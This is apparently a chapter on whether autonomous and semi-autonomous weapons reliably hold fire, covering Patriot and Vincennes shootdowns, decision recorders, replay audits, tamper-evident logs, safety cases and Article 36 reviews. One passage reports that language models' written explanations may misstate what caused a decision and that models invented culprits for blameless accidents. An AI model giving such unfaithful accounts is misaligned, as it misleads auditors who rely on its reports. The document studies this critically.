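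The best-known figures for Iron Dome are of little use in judging this decision. The Israeli military usually claims that the system intercepts about 90% of the rockets it engages. Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued from videos of the fighting in 2012 that the true rate was far lower then. Both rates cover only rockets that the system tried to hit. Assessing its restraint would require knowing how many of the rockets it ignored landed in defended areas. If it ignored 600 rockets and 6 of them hit a town, its error rate when holding fire would be 1%, whatever its interception rate. The opposite error, intercepting a harmless rocket, is harder to count because the interception also destroys the evidence that the rocket was harmless.

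Iron Dome's calculation also assumes that the object is a rocket. Patriot crews in 2003 had to make that kind of identification, and it went wrong.

### Munitions that give up or can be called off

The American CBU-105 bomb releases 40 small munitions called skeets over a group of vehicles. According to CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), each skeet uses laser and infrared sensors to find and attack an armoured vehicle by itself. One bomb can cover 1,500 by 500 feet, or 15 acres if it releases the skeets from higher up. The Department of Defense classes such weapons as semi-autonomous because a person chooses the group of targets.

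A skeet that finds no armoured vehicle is meant to destroy itself, and to become inert if that fails. Textron, the manufacturer, advertised that fewer than 1% would remain dangerous on the ground. Human Rights Watch investigated attacks in Yemen in 2015 and found skeets that had neither hit a vehicle nor destroyed themselves, but a search of a few sites can't establish how often the mechanism fails.

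Even a perfect self-destruct mechanism would only deal with what happens after a skeet holds fire. Whether a skeet fires on a bus depends on how well its sensors distinguish a bus from an armoured vehicle. CNAS reports that American forces used the bomb in Iraq in 2003 "with devastating effect", which is evidence that skeets hit vehicles. Judging how reliably skeets hold fire would also require knowing what else they flew over.

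Designers of autonomous weapons have relied on limits on where and for how long a weapon searches, as well as on the target profile. The American CAPTOR mine, which entered service in 1979, lay in deep water, ignored surface ships and released a torpedo only when it detected a hostile submarine. CNAS considers the risk of a false engagement extremely low, because there were no civilian objects under the sea and friendly submarines knew where the mines were. Much of that safety came from the location, so the mine's record would be a poor guide to how similar software would behave on a road.

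The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS), a small American loitering weapon, had a harder task. It could fly 70 miles, search 62 square miles for missile launchers and destroy any target that matched its profile. It passed its tests, but the Department of Defense never fielded it. CNAS explains that officials thought the risk of false engagements was too high, especially if the weapon searched a larger area or for longer. A data link would have let an operator intervene, but also raised the cost and given an opponent something to attack.

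Many later loitering munitions do have such a link. Israel Aerospace Industries advertises that an operator can abort a Harop's attack and send the munition back to circling, and AeroVironment advertises a similar "wave-off" for its Switchblade. These descriptions establish that the feature exists, but a buyer would also need to know how many abort commands arrived too late and how often operators failed to send one when they should have.

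### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise each engagement, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator intervenes. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a system built to fight nuclear missiles at the edge of space. He argues that its logic was too "brittle" for the crowded lower sky, where misidentification is much more likely. The Army originally told crews not to use automatic mode, but came to rely on it after the 1991 Gulf War.

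**The Tornado.** On 23 March 2003, local time, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (Ministry of Defence, 2004) summarises the British inquiry, which thought the classification criteria covered too many of the world's missiles and should have been much tighter, based on what Iraq had. The battery also sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, to which a friendly aircraft should reply automatically, but received no answer. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they fired at the aircraft.

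The aircraft's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. The battery could send one encrypted type of IFF signal, but nobody had loaded the codes for a second type that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew spoke to headquarters through a neighbouring battery and had limited information about the aircraft around them. The inquiry thought better information would probably have helped them recognise the Tornado as friendly.

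The crew could also have waited, and the inquiry found that the software would then probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But they had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigation found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures. The failure to hold fire was therefore largely built into the rules and the software.

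The classification should have reflected how heavily friendly aircraft outnumbered missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles, a ratio of more than 4,000 to 1. Suppose the prior odds that a track is friendly are roughly 4,000 to 1, one friendly aircraft in 20 fails to answer an IFF signal, and missiles never answer. Silence is then 20 times as likely from a missile, but the odds are still 200 to 1 that a silent track is friendly. For a missile to be even as likely as not, the flight path would have to be 200 times as common among missiles as among silent friendly aircraft. Broad criteria couldn't provide evidence that strong. The board also found that the encrypted IFF system had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises.

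**The F/A-18.** After the Tornado incident, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. According to Hawley, they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April, interference between radars produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. An officer at the command centre ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for a missile that did not exist, found an American F/A-18 and destroyed it.

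Hysteresis was missing here because, after the standby setting had removed permission to fire, a single order restored it in full without a new check of the track.

According to the official summary, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. In that version, people decided to fire on bad evidence, whereas in Hawley's account nobody meant to fire yet. The summary adds that two batteries and the command centre all reported a missile, and that each one's report made the other two more confident. But *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of military software accidents, explains that Patriot radars close together could create false tracks when they followed the same aircraft. If that happened here, the reports shared a cause, and their agreement was much weaker evidence than it seemed.

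Patriot operators can also abort an interceptor in flight. An Army board decided that there had been enough evidence to abort, and recommended reprimanding the officer who had not. Hawley considers this hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. US Central Command later said that no disciplinary action was warranted.

In a third incident, between the two shootdowns, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired a missile at it, but nobody was hurt.

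After the second shootdown, the Air Force withdrew the batteries' authority to fire even in self-defence and required its own approval for each engagement. Hawley writes that this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for such a request. There were no more Patriot launches in that campaign, but there were also no more Iraqi missiles to shoot at, so the lack of further shootdowns isn't evidence of better judgement.

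The Defense Science Board called for more operator control, supported by changes to the software, displays and training. It also called for protected corridors for returning aircraft and a repair to the IFF system. The British inquiry led to recommendations for an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. By 2017, according to Hawley, the Army had added oversight to its firing decisions and taught crews to question the system's classifications, but had not made training substantially longer. He reports that similar errors still occurred in tests of new software, particularly when events departed from the script. These errors are more worrying than the original accidents because the problem was already known.

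### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Unlike the Patriot software, which misclassified its targets, the ship's Aegis combat system had accurate data that should have counted against an attack, but the crew misread it.

The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from an airfield that the Iranian military also used. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) describes how an operator picked up an IFF signal associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. He had pointed the IFF equipment at the airfield, and it did not automatically follow the departing airliner, so the signal may have come from another aircraft. The crew labelled the airliner an F-14, and it did not answer their radio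 warnings.

The captain received correct altitude reports until the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away. Then a crew member began to report that it was descending, as an attacking fighter might, although it was climbing. The captain decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first false report. He had less than five minutes in total to deal with the aircraft.

Investigators have never settled why the crew made this mistake. The official inquiry blamed stress and an expectation of attack. *Machine Failing* gives more weight to the displays, which showed altitude but not whether it was rising or falling, so operators had to compare successive readings in their heads. An engineer at the manufacturer, RCA, had pressed for a rate-of-change indicator in the mid-1970s. A change of track numbers may also have contributed. Aegis gave the airliner a new number, and its old one went to an American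 aircraft that was descending to land on a carrier. A crew member who asked for the altitude under the old number would have received the American aircraft's altitude. The munition whose tracking software gives a launcher's old number to a lorry has the same weakness.

The correct altitude might not have saved the airliner. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who reviewed the investigation, doubted that this one item would have changed the outcome, because the aircraft had not replied by radio and was heading towards the ship. He still recommended considering a display that would show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. CNAS suggests that better automation for combining the data might have prevented the disaster. That is plausible for the altitude error, but automation alone would not have corrected the mistaken IFF reading. The software would also have had to check that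 each signal came from the aircraft on the screen.

### Recent battlefield cases

In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg, of the same class as Vincennes, shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed a second jet. The Navy published its findings a year later. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that the ship misidentified the jet during a deployment under constant threat from Houthi missiles and drones, and that officials considered the accident preventable. The Navy has a code word, "Bittersweet", for possible friendly fire. Seck's *Five minutes of chaos* reports that by the time commanders saw what was coming, it was too late for that call to avert the disaster. A working abort procedure did not help because commanders understood the situation only after the last abort time.

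As Horowitz described, drones in Ukraine increasingly carry software that keeps them on a target after jamming cuts the radio link. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) distinguish this "last mile targeting" from systems that are autonomous throughout an engagement. A drone that only follows a vehicle an operator chose isn't an autonomous weapon in the sense used here, but once the link is cut, nobody can call it off if a family comes into view.

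Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with drones on 1 June 2025. The Security Service of Ukraine said operators controlled the drones, and some that lost their signal used AI to continue along planned routes to their targets. This suggests people chose the targets and software completed some of the attacks. The targets were bombers parked on military airfields, and their status was unlikely to change late in the attack, so the operation was a weak test of whether the drones would hold fire, even if every drone worked as intended.

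A drone that searches for its own targets would be a stronger test. In the same month, Ukraine's military intelligence agency described a Russian drone, the V2U, which it said could find and select targets using onboard AI. The agency was describing an opponent's weapon and had studied its components. Components can show that a drone can process images on board, but not how its users set its target profile, whether an operator was watching, or what would make it abandon an attack. Neither agency published a count of aborted attacks.

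Wood and colleagues acknowledge that much about such systems is classified or only partly public, so researchers sometimes have to infer how they work. The evidence from Ukraine shows that software guides some weapons through their final approach, but because of these gaps it doesn't show how often those weapons hold fire correctly.

### Why operational records mislead

The false engagements are the best documented part of this history because governments investigate when aircraft are shot down and people die, even when investigating is difficult. The British parliament's Public Accounts Committee, in its *Twenty-First Report*, records a 12-month delay in the Tornado case, caused partly by trouble obtaining American data in a usable format. Researchers then study what governments have published. The chapter on operators in *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air-defence systems, centres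 on the Patriot incidents and the shootdowns of three airliners, including Flight 655.

When a crew correctly holds fire, there is no wreckage and usually no public report. The event may leave no trace unless the weapon records why it didn't fire. Judging Patriot by the published cases would therefore wrongly suggest that its batteries failed almost every time they met a friendly aircraft.

The error rate depends on what one counts.

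| What counts as an opportunity | Incidents | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 12 engagements, the figure in *Machine Failing* | 3, including the F-16 | 25% |
| 11 engagements, Hawley's figure | 2 | 18% |
| 41,000 coalition sorties | 2 | 0.005% |
| Each time a battery could have observed a friendly aircraft, if this happened 2 million times | 2 | 0.0001% |

The last row uses an invented total, because the Defense Science Board says only that the number was "in the millions". All four rates are arithmetically correct, and a critic or a manufacturer could choose whichever suited them. The first two count only occasions when somebody fired, or nearly did, so they leave out restraint. The last two include many aircraft that never looked like a missile, so holding fire on them required no judgement.

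The most useful denominator would be the number of times the software classified a friendly aircraft as a missile while someone could still have stopped the engagement. Given two failures, the crews stopped none of the false attacks if there were only two such cases, but 99% of them if there were 200. *Machine Failing* reports that Patriot radars locked on to friendly aircraft so often that pilots feared flying near them, and Hawley mentions anecdotes of close calls in 1991. Both suggest that the number was well above two, but neither gives a count.

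One partial count comes from the month before the Vincennes incident, when American ships in the Gulf challenged aircraft by radio 150 times. Of those aircraft, 125 were Iranian military and only two were commercial, so crews had little practice at challenging airliners. None of the challenges ended in a shootdown, which shows that crews could hold fire while they waited for more information. But a challenge is an early step, and most of these aircraft probably never came close enough to make firing a serious option.

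The same problem affects comparisons between people and machines. CNAS cites an analysis of operations in Afghanistan in which about half of the civilian casualties caused by American forces resulted from misidentified targets. People made most of the misidentifications, but they were also making most of the decisions, so the figure doesn't show that software would have made fewer mistakes. CNAS also states that weapons with autonomous functions have proved "effective, reliable, and safe in combat". Its examples show that these weapons have long been used, but they don't establish a rate of false engagements.

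Even a careful investigation may give a distorted account. The first official statement about Flight 655 described an aircraft diving outside its usual air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. The investigation found that the aircraft had been climbing inside the corridor. The final report concentrated on the crew. *Machine Failing* counts more than 70 references to the captain in its 153 pages and none to RCA, which had designed the display. The report therefore offers many lessons about stress but very few about software.

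People notice missed engagements only when they do damage. In 1991, a software timing error left a Patriot battery unable to track an incoming Scud missile, which hit a barracks in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. Investigators found the error, but technicians already knew about it and had written a correction. If the Scud had fallen in empty desert, an observer would have seen the battery hold fire on a harmless missile and might have recorded the fault as a success.

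## Records, audits and safety cases

The Patriot battery that missed the Scud in 1991 had been running for more than 100 hours, according to *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by GAO, the agency that audits the American government for Congress. Its software error had grown over that time, until the battery searched for the missile in the wrong place. When a munition does not fire, an auditor needs a record of what happened inside it to tell whether it held fire as intended or had a fault of this kind.

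*Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), written for American national security agencies, argues that investigators should be able to re-create an unlawful attack from such records, even though this makes systems more expensive. Auditing whether a weapon holds fire when it should requires the same records for attacks that did not take place.

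### What the recorder should store

*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a draft standard for the robot equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. The recorder can store sensor readings, the state of the wireless link, and each decision with a reason. It can also store each motor's commanded position and the position it reached. On a munition, comparing the two would reveal when a command never took effect, as happened with the Golden Horde bombs.

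The recorder logs the time from both its own clock and the robot's, because the two may differ. If a munition's camera clock ran a second ahead of its computer's clock, an abort could appear to come before the image that prompted it.

The draft standard makes recording the decision and its reason optional. A weapon's recorder should always store both, along with the target's track number, the permission state and the results of the sensors' health checks. *SecODD* (2026), a proposal for automated cyber defence, adds software and model versions, confidence scores, the actions the software considered and any human override.

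A fatal crash in 2018 shows why investigators need to know the rule behind a decision. A self-driving test car operated by Uber struck a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the American agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last ten seconds from the car's records. The car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing its classification of her, and discarded her earlier positions each time. It recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Its software then suppressed braking for one second, following a rule the designers had added because they worried that false alarms would cause sudden manoeuvres. The system reported no sensor failure. An investigator who knew only that the car had not braked might have looked for a broken part, but during that second the software was following its design.

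### One log, and one changed entry

The munition that searches for rocket launchers on a forest track can fire when the odds that a vehicle is a launcher exceed 50:1. As before, the first image raises the odds to 90:1, and a thermal image that shows no generator heat lowers them to 18:1. Suppose the recorder stores these invented entries as the munition turns to line up a dive.

| Entry | Time | Record |
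|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02:00.0 | Decision software 4.2, classifier 17. Inside permitted area. Radio link working, no operator command. Permission: track |
| 2 | 14:02:03.2 | Main camera, image 611, self-check passed. Track 8 labelled as launcher. Odds 90:1 |
| 3 | 14:02:03.3 | Odds above 50:1. Permission: attack. Turn towards track 8 begins |
| 4 | 14:02:05.0 | Thermal camera, image 87, self-check passed. Temperatures from 6 to 31°C |
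| 5 | 14:02:05.1 | Track 8 shows no generator heat. Odds 18:1 |
| 6 | 14:02:05.2 | Odds below 50:1. Permission: track. Munition resumes circling, control surfaces moved as commanded. No operator command |

The munition had permission to attack, its link worked and nobody ordered it to stop. It held fire because new evidence from a working camera lowered the odds that the same vehicle was a valid target to below the threshold, so this counts as restraint.

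Entry 4 could instead record a failed self-check and 12°C at every pixel, with the other five entries unchanged. An observer on the ground would still see the munition hold fire, but it would have done so because the thermal camera had stopped working and the software misclassified a blank image as a cold vehicle. Without that image, the odds would have stayed at 90:1 and the munition would have attacked.

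A better design might also hold fire when the thermal camera fails, because a rule requires a working one. That would be restraint, and entry 6 would then record that rule as the reason.

### Replaying the decision

A replay can test whether the reason recorded in the log caused the software's decision. The auditor loads the same software and classifier onto a test computer, feeds in the recorded inputs at the recorded times, and checks that it produces the same log entries. If the munition held fire but attacks in the replay, the log may lack an input that mattered, somebody may have altered the log, or the software may not give the same result every time.

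The auditor then replaces the thermal image with one of a vehicle whose generator is running. In the example, 90% of launchers and 50% of lorries show this heat, so the odds should rise to 162:1 and the munition should keep its permission. If it still holds fire, the missing heat does not fully explain its decision. In the altered log, the auditor instead removes the blank image. The replayed munition then keeps its permission, which confirms that the dead camera caused it to hold fire.

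Changing one input can mislead when either of two causes would have been enough. Suppose the munition had also drifted out of its permitted area just as the thermal image arrived. Restoring the heat would not restore the permission, and neither would moving the munition back inside. The auditor has to change both. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, an auditing method for groups of robots and AI programs, look for a minimal set of changes that reverses the outcome, sometimes while holding other facts fixed. They score each cause in the set as

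responsibility = 1 / (facts changed + facts held fixed)

The heat and the location therefore score ½ each. The method can also treat a missing command, such as an abort that an operator should have sent, as a cause.

To replay a decision exactly, Du and Chen need fixed model weights, fixed random seeds and a computer that runs one replay at a time. Running several together can change the order in which the computer adds numbers, and therefore how it rounds them. A rounding difference is unlikely to matter at odds of 18:1, but it could reverse a decision when the odds are almost exactly 50:1. When exact replay isn't possible, Du and Chen run each version many times and estimate how much the change affects the probability of the outcome.

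### Why a written explanation is weaker

If a language model helped to plan the munition's attacks, it could explain its decisions in words, such as "I held fire because the vehicle was cold." This explanation might not describe the process that led to the decision. The model could write the same sentence whether or not the thermal camera was working. The experiments on test recognition showed that a model's written reasoning can also leave out something that affects its behaviour.

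Du and Chen found a related weakness when language models explained other machines' accidents. They gave the models simulated accidents for which nobody was to blame, with "NONE" as a possible answer. The models named a culprit in every run. The researchers built this benchmark themselves, and their main model, Qwen2.5-72B, is far behind the best current models. The result is still a reason not to let a language model decide alone why a munition held fire, because it may supply a cause even when there was none.

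*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers of AI agents record reasoning traces, including rejected plans. An auditor can use these traces as leads, changing each stated reason in a replay to see whether the decision changes.

### Records that never reach the auditor

A munition that completes its attack destroys its own recorder, so it has to transmit its data beforehand. Altmann (2024) suggests in *Verification Is Possible* that weapons which destroy themselves send their records to the control station before the attack. He was writing about remotely operated weapons, which need a link to attack at all. An autonomous munition may attack when jamming has cut its link and it cannot send its records.

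A working link also has limited capacity. At 1 megabit per second, a 1-megabyte image takes 8 seconds to send, which is the length of the whole dive in the earlier example. The six log entries would take less than a hundredth of a second, so the munition should send them first. Decisions to hold fire are easier to document if the munition lands where someone can recover it.

Storage also limits how much a recorder can keep. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) reports that an aircraft's recorder typically holds 17 to 25 hours of data, but a car's may hold as little as 30 seconds. Both overwrite their oldest data. A munition that circled for 40 minutes with a 30-second memory would lose the record of nearly every decision not to fire. Its recorder could instead preserve the data from the 15 seconds before and after each change of permission.

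The recorder also has to be running. The US Army did not collect the data needed to judge how well Patriot worked in the 1991 Gulf War. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found strong evidence of success in only about 9% of engagements. The Army later added recorders, but some were not operating during Patriot's nine intercepts in Iraq in 2003, according to Government Executive's *Army claims perfect missile interception record in Iraq war* (2003).

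Designers could prevent a weapon from attacking unless its recorder is working. Similarly, the Uber car could hand control back to its operator when data recording failed. Such a rule conflicts with Winfield and colleagues' principle that a recorder should never affect the robot's operation, and it would let a memory fault stop an attack. A commander might accept that for attacks on trucks but not for a gun defending a ship.

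Even when a log survives, an army will want to limit who reads it, because it can reveal what makes a munition hold fire, and an opponent could exploit that. Auditors need clearance to see the logs, but they must also be independent of the unit and the manufacturer.

### What hashes and signatures can prove

An army or a manufacturer may want to alter a log that shows its mistake. Hashes, which are short codes that a computer calculates from a record, can expose such changes because altering a single character produces a different code. If each entry's hash also covers the previous entry's hash, the entries form a chain.

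Suppose the thermal camera failed, and a week later somebody changes entry 4 from "failed" to "passed". This changes the hashes of entries 4, 5 and 6, so the final hash no longer matches the copy that the munition sent during the mission. A digital signature, which the recorder makes with a secret key, also shows which recorder produced the entries. The techniques are well established, and *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) notes that tamper-evident logs predate current AI systems.

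The copy has to be out of reach of anyone who might alter the log. Gubrud and Altmann's *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013) proposes that an international body hold the hashes while each state keeps its own records. Within one country, an inspector outside the chain of command could hold them. The checksum in Winfield and colleagues' draft can reveal accidental damage, but it gives less protection against tampering because someone who alters a record can calculate a new checksum to match.

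Hashes and signatures cannot show that the original entry was true. If the thermal camera's self-check wrongly reports "passed", the recorder signs the error and the hash still matches. *Faramesh* (2026), a design for controlling AI agents, has the same limit, because it relies on trusted software to write its log correctly. That log can prove which decision the software made, but not whether other systems carried it out. Auditors therefore need independent evidence, such as footage from another drone. They can also check entries against the raw data. A thermal image in which every pixel reads 12°C would reveal that the camera had failed, even if the self-check had passed.

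Missing log entries need a separate rule. Du and Chen treat a deleted entry as uncertainty about whoever wrote it, never as proof of innocence. By the same reasoning, a unit that has lost the logs for some missions cannot count those missions as examples of restraint.

### Sampling decisions not to fire

*Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security and Defence* (2021) observes that decisions with expected or good results may escape scrutiny. Most decisions not to fire fall into this category because nothing visible happens. Altmann would check attacks at random or when someone raises doubts, but his scheme does not cover decisions to hold fire.

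Suppose a unit's munitions examine 10,000 vehicles and attack 200. The auditors review every attack, then group the 9,800 non-engagements by how close the munition came to firing. They give the closest cases the most scrutiny, and use replay to find those in which the munition held fire because of a fault.

| Non-engagements | Cases | Audited | Faults found | Estimated faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
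| Permission granted, then lost | 200 | 200 | 10 | 10 |
| Odds above 10:1 but never above 50:1 | 600 | 100 | 4 | 24 |
| Odds never above 10:1 | 9,000 | 300 | 1 | 30 |
| Total | 9,800 | 600 | 15 | 64 |

The auditors found faults in 2.5% of the cases they examined, but this overstates the overall fault rate because they concentrated on close decisions. Scaling each group up to its full size gives an estimated 64 faults, or about 0.7% of all non-engagements. Nearly half of that estimate comes from one fault found in the last group. The 95% confidence interval for that group runs from almost none to about 165 faults, so the auditors should sample more of it before relying on the total.

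A munition with a dead main camera would not appear in the table, because it would never detect a vehicle to examine. Auditors also need to review the images from randomly chosen minutes of flight in which the software reported nothing. They should choose their sample only after the inspector has received the hashes, so that nobody can alter the selected logs beforehand. To avoid hindsight bias, they should judge each decision before learning what the vehicle turned out to be.

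### A safety case for restraint

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, set out a process for building a broader "assurance case" for American military systems. Its top claim is that the system, used within its defined scope, will achieve its intended results without unacceptable risk throughout its life. The framework leaves the acceptable level of risk to each programme. For the munition, the top claim might be:

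*With decision software 4.2 and classifier 17, used against rocket launchers on forest tracks in daylight, the munition strikes in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters that require restraint, and strikes at least 90% of valid targets.*

The last part prevents a munition that never fires from satisfying the claim.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote templates for such cases for Dstl, the British defence laboratory. They break the top claim into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. They also write down "defeaters", reasons to doubt a claim. A case for the munition might look like this.

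| Supporting claim | Evidence | A doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The rules for holding fire cover the situations the munition will meet | Lawyers' review of the rules and expected responses | No rule covers a crew that surrenders |
| The software follows the rules | Proof by model checker | The tracker gives a lorry the launcher's old number |
| The munition detects decisive changes in time | Paired simulations and live trials | The mannequins were warmer than real people |
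| An abort command changes the flight path in time | Flight trials with inert munitions | A faulty software load blocks the command |
| The munition responds safely when a sensor fails | Trials with deliberately caused faults | The monitor relies on the same failed sensor |
| Auditors can tell restraint from a fault | Blind audits of logs with known causes | The self-check passes a dead camera |

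Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that a claim is false. A log showing that the munition had a clear view of a civilian in time to hold fire, but struck anyway, would count against the claim about detection, and the designers would have to repair the munition or narrow the claim. An undercutting defeater removes a reason for believing the claim. If the mannequins in the trials were too warm, the munition may still detect people well, but the trials are no longer evidence that it does, and the testers need to run new ones.

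The argument also has to show that the supporting claims together establish the top one. Suppose the munition fails to recognise a reason to hold fire in just under 1 in 1,000 encounters, and fails to carry out an abort in just under 1 in 1,000 more. Each failure rate is below the limit of 1 in 1,000, but the combined rate is almost twice the limit.

The people who write a safety case usually want to field the weapon, so their work can become a search for favourable evidence. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest building a counter-case to try to refute the claim, and a separate team could do this for the munition. They describe calculating overall confidence as a research topic and expect most assessments to be qualitative, so a single percentage for confidence in the whole case would be more precise than their method can support.

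### What would reopen the case

Under Kapusta and colleagues' framework, a system's assurance lasts only while the system stays within its scope, works effectively and poses acceptable risks. They call for reassessment at regular intervals, after major changes, and when somebody identifies an unexpected risk. For the munition, the designers could agree on more specific triggers before it enters service:

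- an investigation confirms a false engagement
- the audited share of silences caused by faults exceeds a set limit, such as 1%
- the classifier's confidence no longer matches how often it is right
- commanders want to use the munition on new terrain or against new targets
- opponents start to disguise launchers or civilian vehicles in a new way
- too many missions have missing or broken logs.

A change to the decision software also reopens the safety case and requires retesting. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes registering the state of each autonomous system's model and tying the system's weapons review to that state. The safety case could use the same register. If the hash of a munition's classifier did not match the registered hash, the case would not cover that munition and the crew should not launch it.

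One false engagement does not disprove the claimed rate. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, there would be a 39% chance of at least one false engagement in 500 encounters that required restraint. Even so, a single false engagement should reopen the safety case, because investigators may find a cause in the log that affects every munition of that type. The case should specify in advance what commanders must do while investigators look for that cause. For example, if evidence in the log implicates the thermal camera, commanders could ground every munition with that camera model and continue to use the others.

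## Legal reviews and international verification

A safety case mainly serves the state that built the weapon. Before that state fields a munition, its lawyers must decide whether anyone could lawfully use it, and they may have access to the safety case, test results and logs. Other governments may also want to know whether the munition will hold fire when it should, but they usually see only its attacks. Even the attacks can reveal little, because public information does not always establish how far people were involved in them, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out.

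### The review under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use "in some or all circumstances".

Each state reviews its own weapons. The article lets the state choose its reviewers and methods, and does not require it to publish the result. The reviewers are usually lawyers in the defence ministry or the armed forces, advised by engineers. They can approve a weapon, reject it or limit its use. For the munition that searches for rocket launchers, they might allow attacks on forest tracks in daylight and forbid attacks in towns.

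Membership of the Protocol is a poor guide to whether a state carries out reviews. Ukraine told the Group of Governmental Experts, the UN forum on these weapons, that some states outside the Protocol have effective review procedures while some that joined it have none (United Nations, 2026, automatic transcript).

### What evidence reviewers can demand

Article 36 gives reviewers no right to particular test results, so their access depends on national rules and on when they become involved. A briefing listed by UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, describes procurement as the phase in which states specify how people and machines will interact, conduct legal reviews and carry out assurance. If the contract for the munition did not require a recorder, lawyers who become involved after delivery will have no logs to review.

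To judge whether the munition can hold fire when the law requires it, the lawyers need the best estimate and the upper bound of its false engagement rate in the conditions where commanders expect to use it. They also need to know its last abort time, which civilian objects fit its target profile, and what it does when a sensor fails.

States disagreed in Geneva about how demanding the tests should be. A draft called for "realistic simulations". Mexico wanted tests to reflect the unpredictability of combat, and Ukraine said that simulations must reproduce the actual circumstances of use. Britain proposed requiring simulations only "when necessary", because other methods may establish a weapon's performance. Britain's proposal is reasonable for some questions. For example, a test flight is better than a simulation for showing that a munition can steer clear in time. But simulation is the only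 affordable way to test thousands of situations, and a programme that decided for itself when simulation was necessary could leave most of those situations untested.

Mexico also said it could accept a reference to "representativeness", following a suggestion by the ICRC. This would add to a requirement for realism, because a thousand simulations could each look exactly like a real road and still be a poor test if they all showed clear weather and empty villages.

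Delegations also disagreed about predictability and reliability. Ukraine argued that any responsible user would want both. Singapore reported that several delegations, including the United Arab Emirates, still questioned what standard these terms would set, and it supported adding "adequately" or "sufficiently". A reviewer cannot determine from either word whether a false engagement rate of 1 in 1,000 is low enough, so a state has to set its own acceptable rate before it sees the results.

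### Software that changes after the review

Lawyers can review a rifle once because it will work the same way ten years later, but a munition's software may change every month. Article 36 refers to a new weapon and does not specify when an updated weapon counts as new.

The expert group's December draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), called for a review of any modification with a "significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects. Britain preferred "material", which it said was more familiar in legal reviews. The chair said on 3 September that he had adopted "material" throughout the text because words such as "substantially" were unhelpfully ambiguous, according to a second transcript (United Nations, 2026).

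Nobody can tell whether retraining a classifier has a material effect without testing the result. Small changes can also add up. Suppose a munition has a false engagement rate of 0.1% when lawyers approve it, and each of the next ten updates adds 0.02 percentage points. The rate triples to 0.3%, even though no single update looks material.

Testers could easily miss this. If they run each update and the version before it on 3,000 recorded encounters that require restraint, each comparison has a 55% chance of showing no change. If they instead compare the tenth update with the version the lawyers approved, they should find about six additional strikes. A state should therefore compare every update with the last version it reviewed.

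Software that learns during use is harder to review because it has no fixed version. Two munitions that leave the factory with identical software could classify the same lorry differently after a week in different places. The December draft would have stopped a weapon from significantly modifying its mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning. But the area, duration and type of target could all stay the same while the classifier gradually changed which objects it classified as launchers. The simplest solution is to freeze the software before launch, collect data during missions, and test any retrained version before it goes into another munition.

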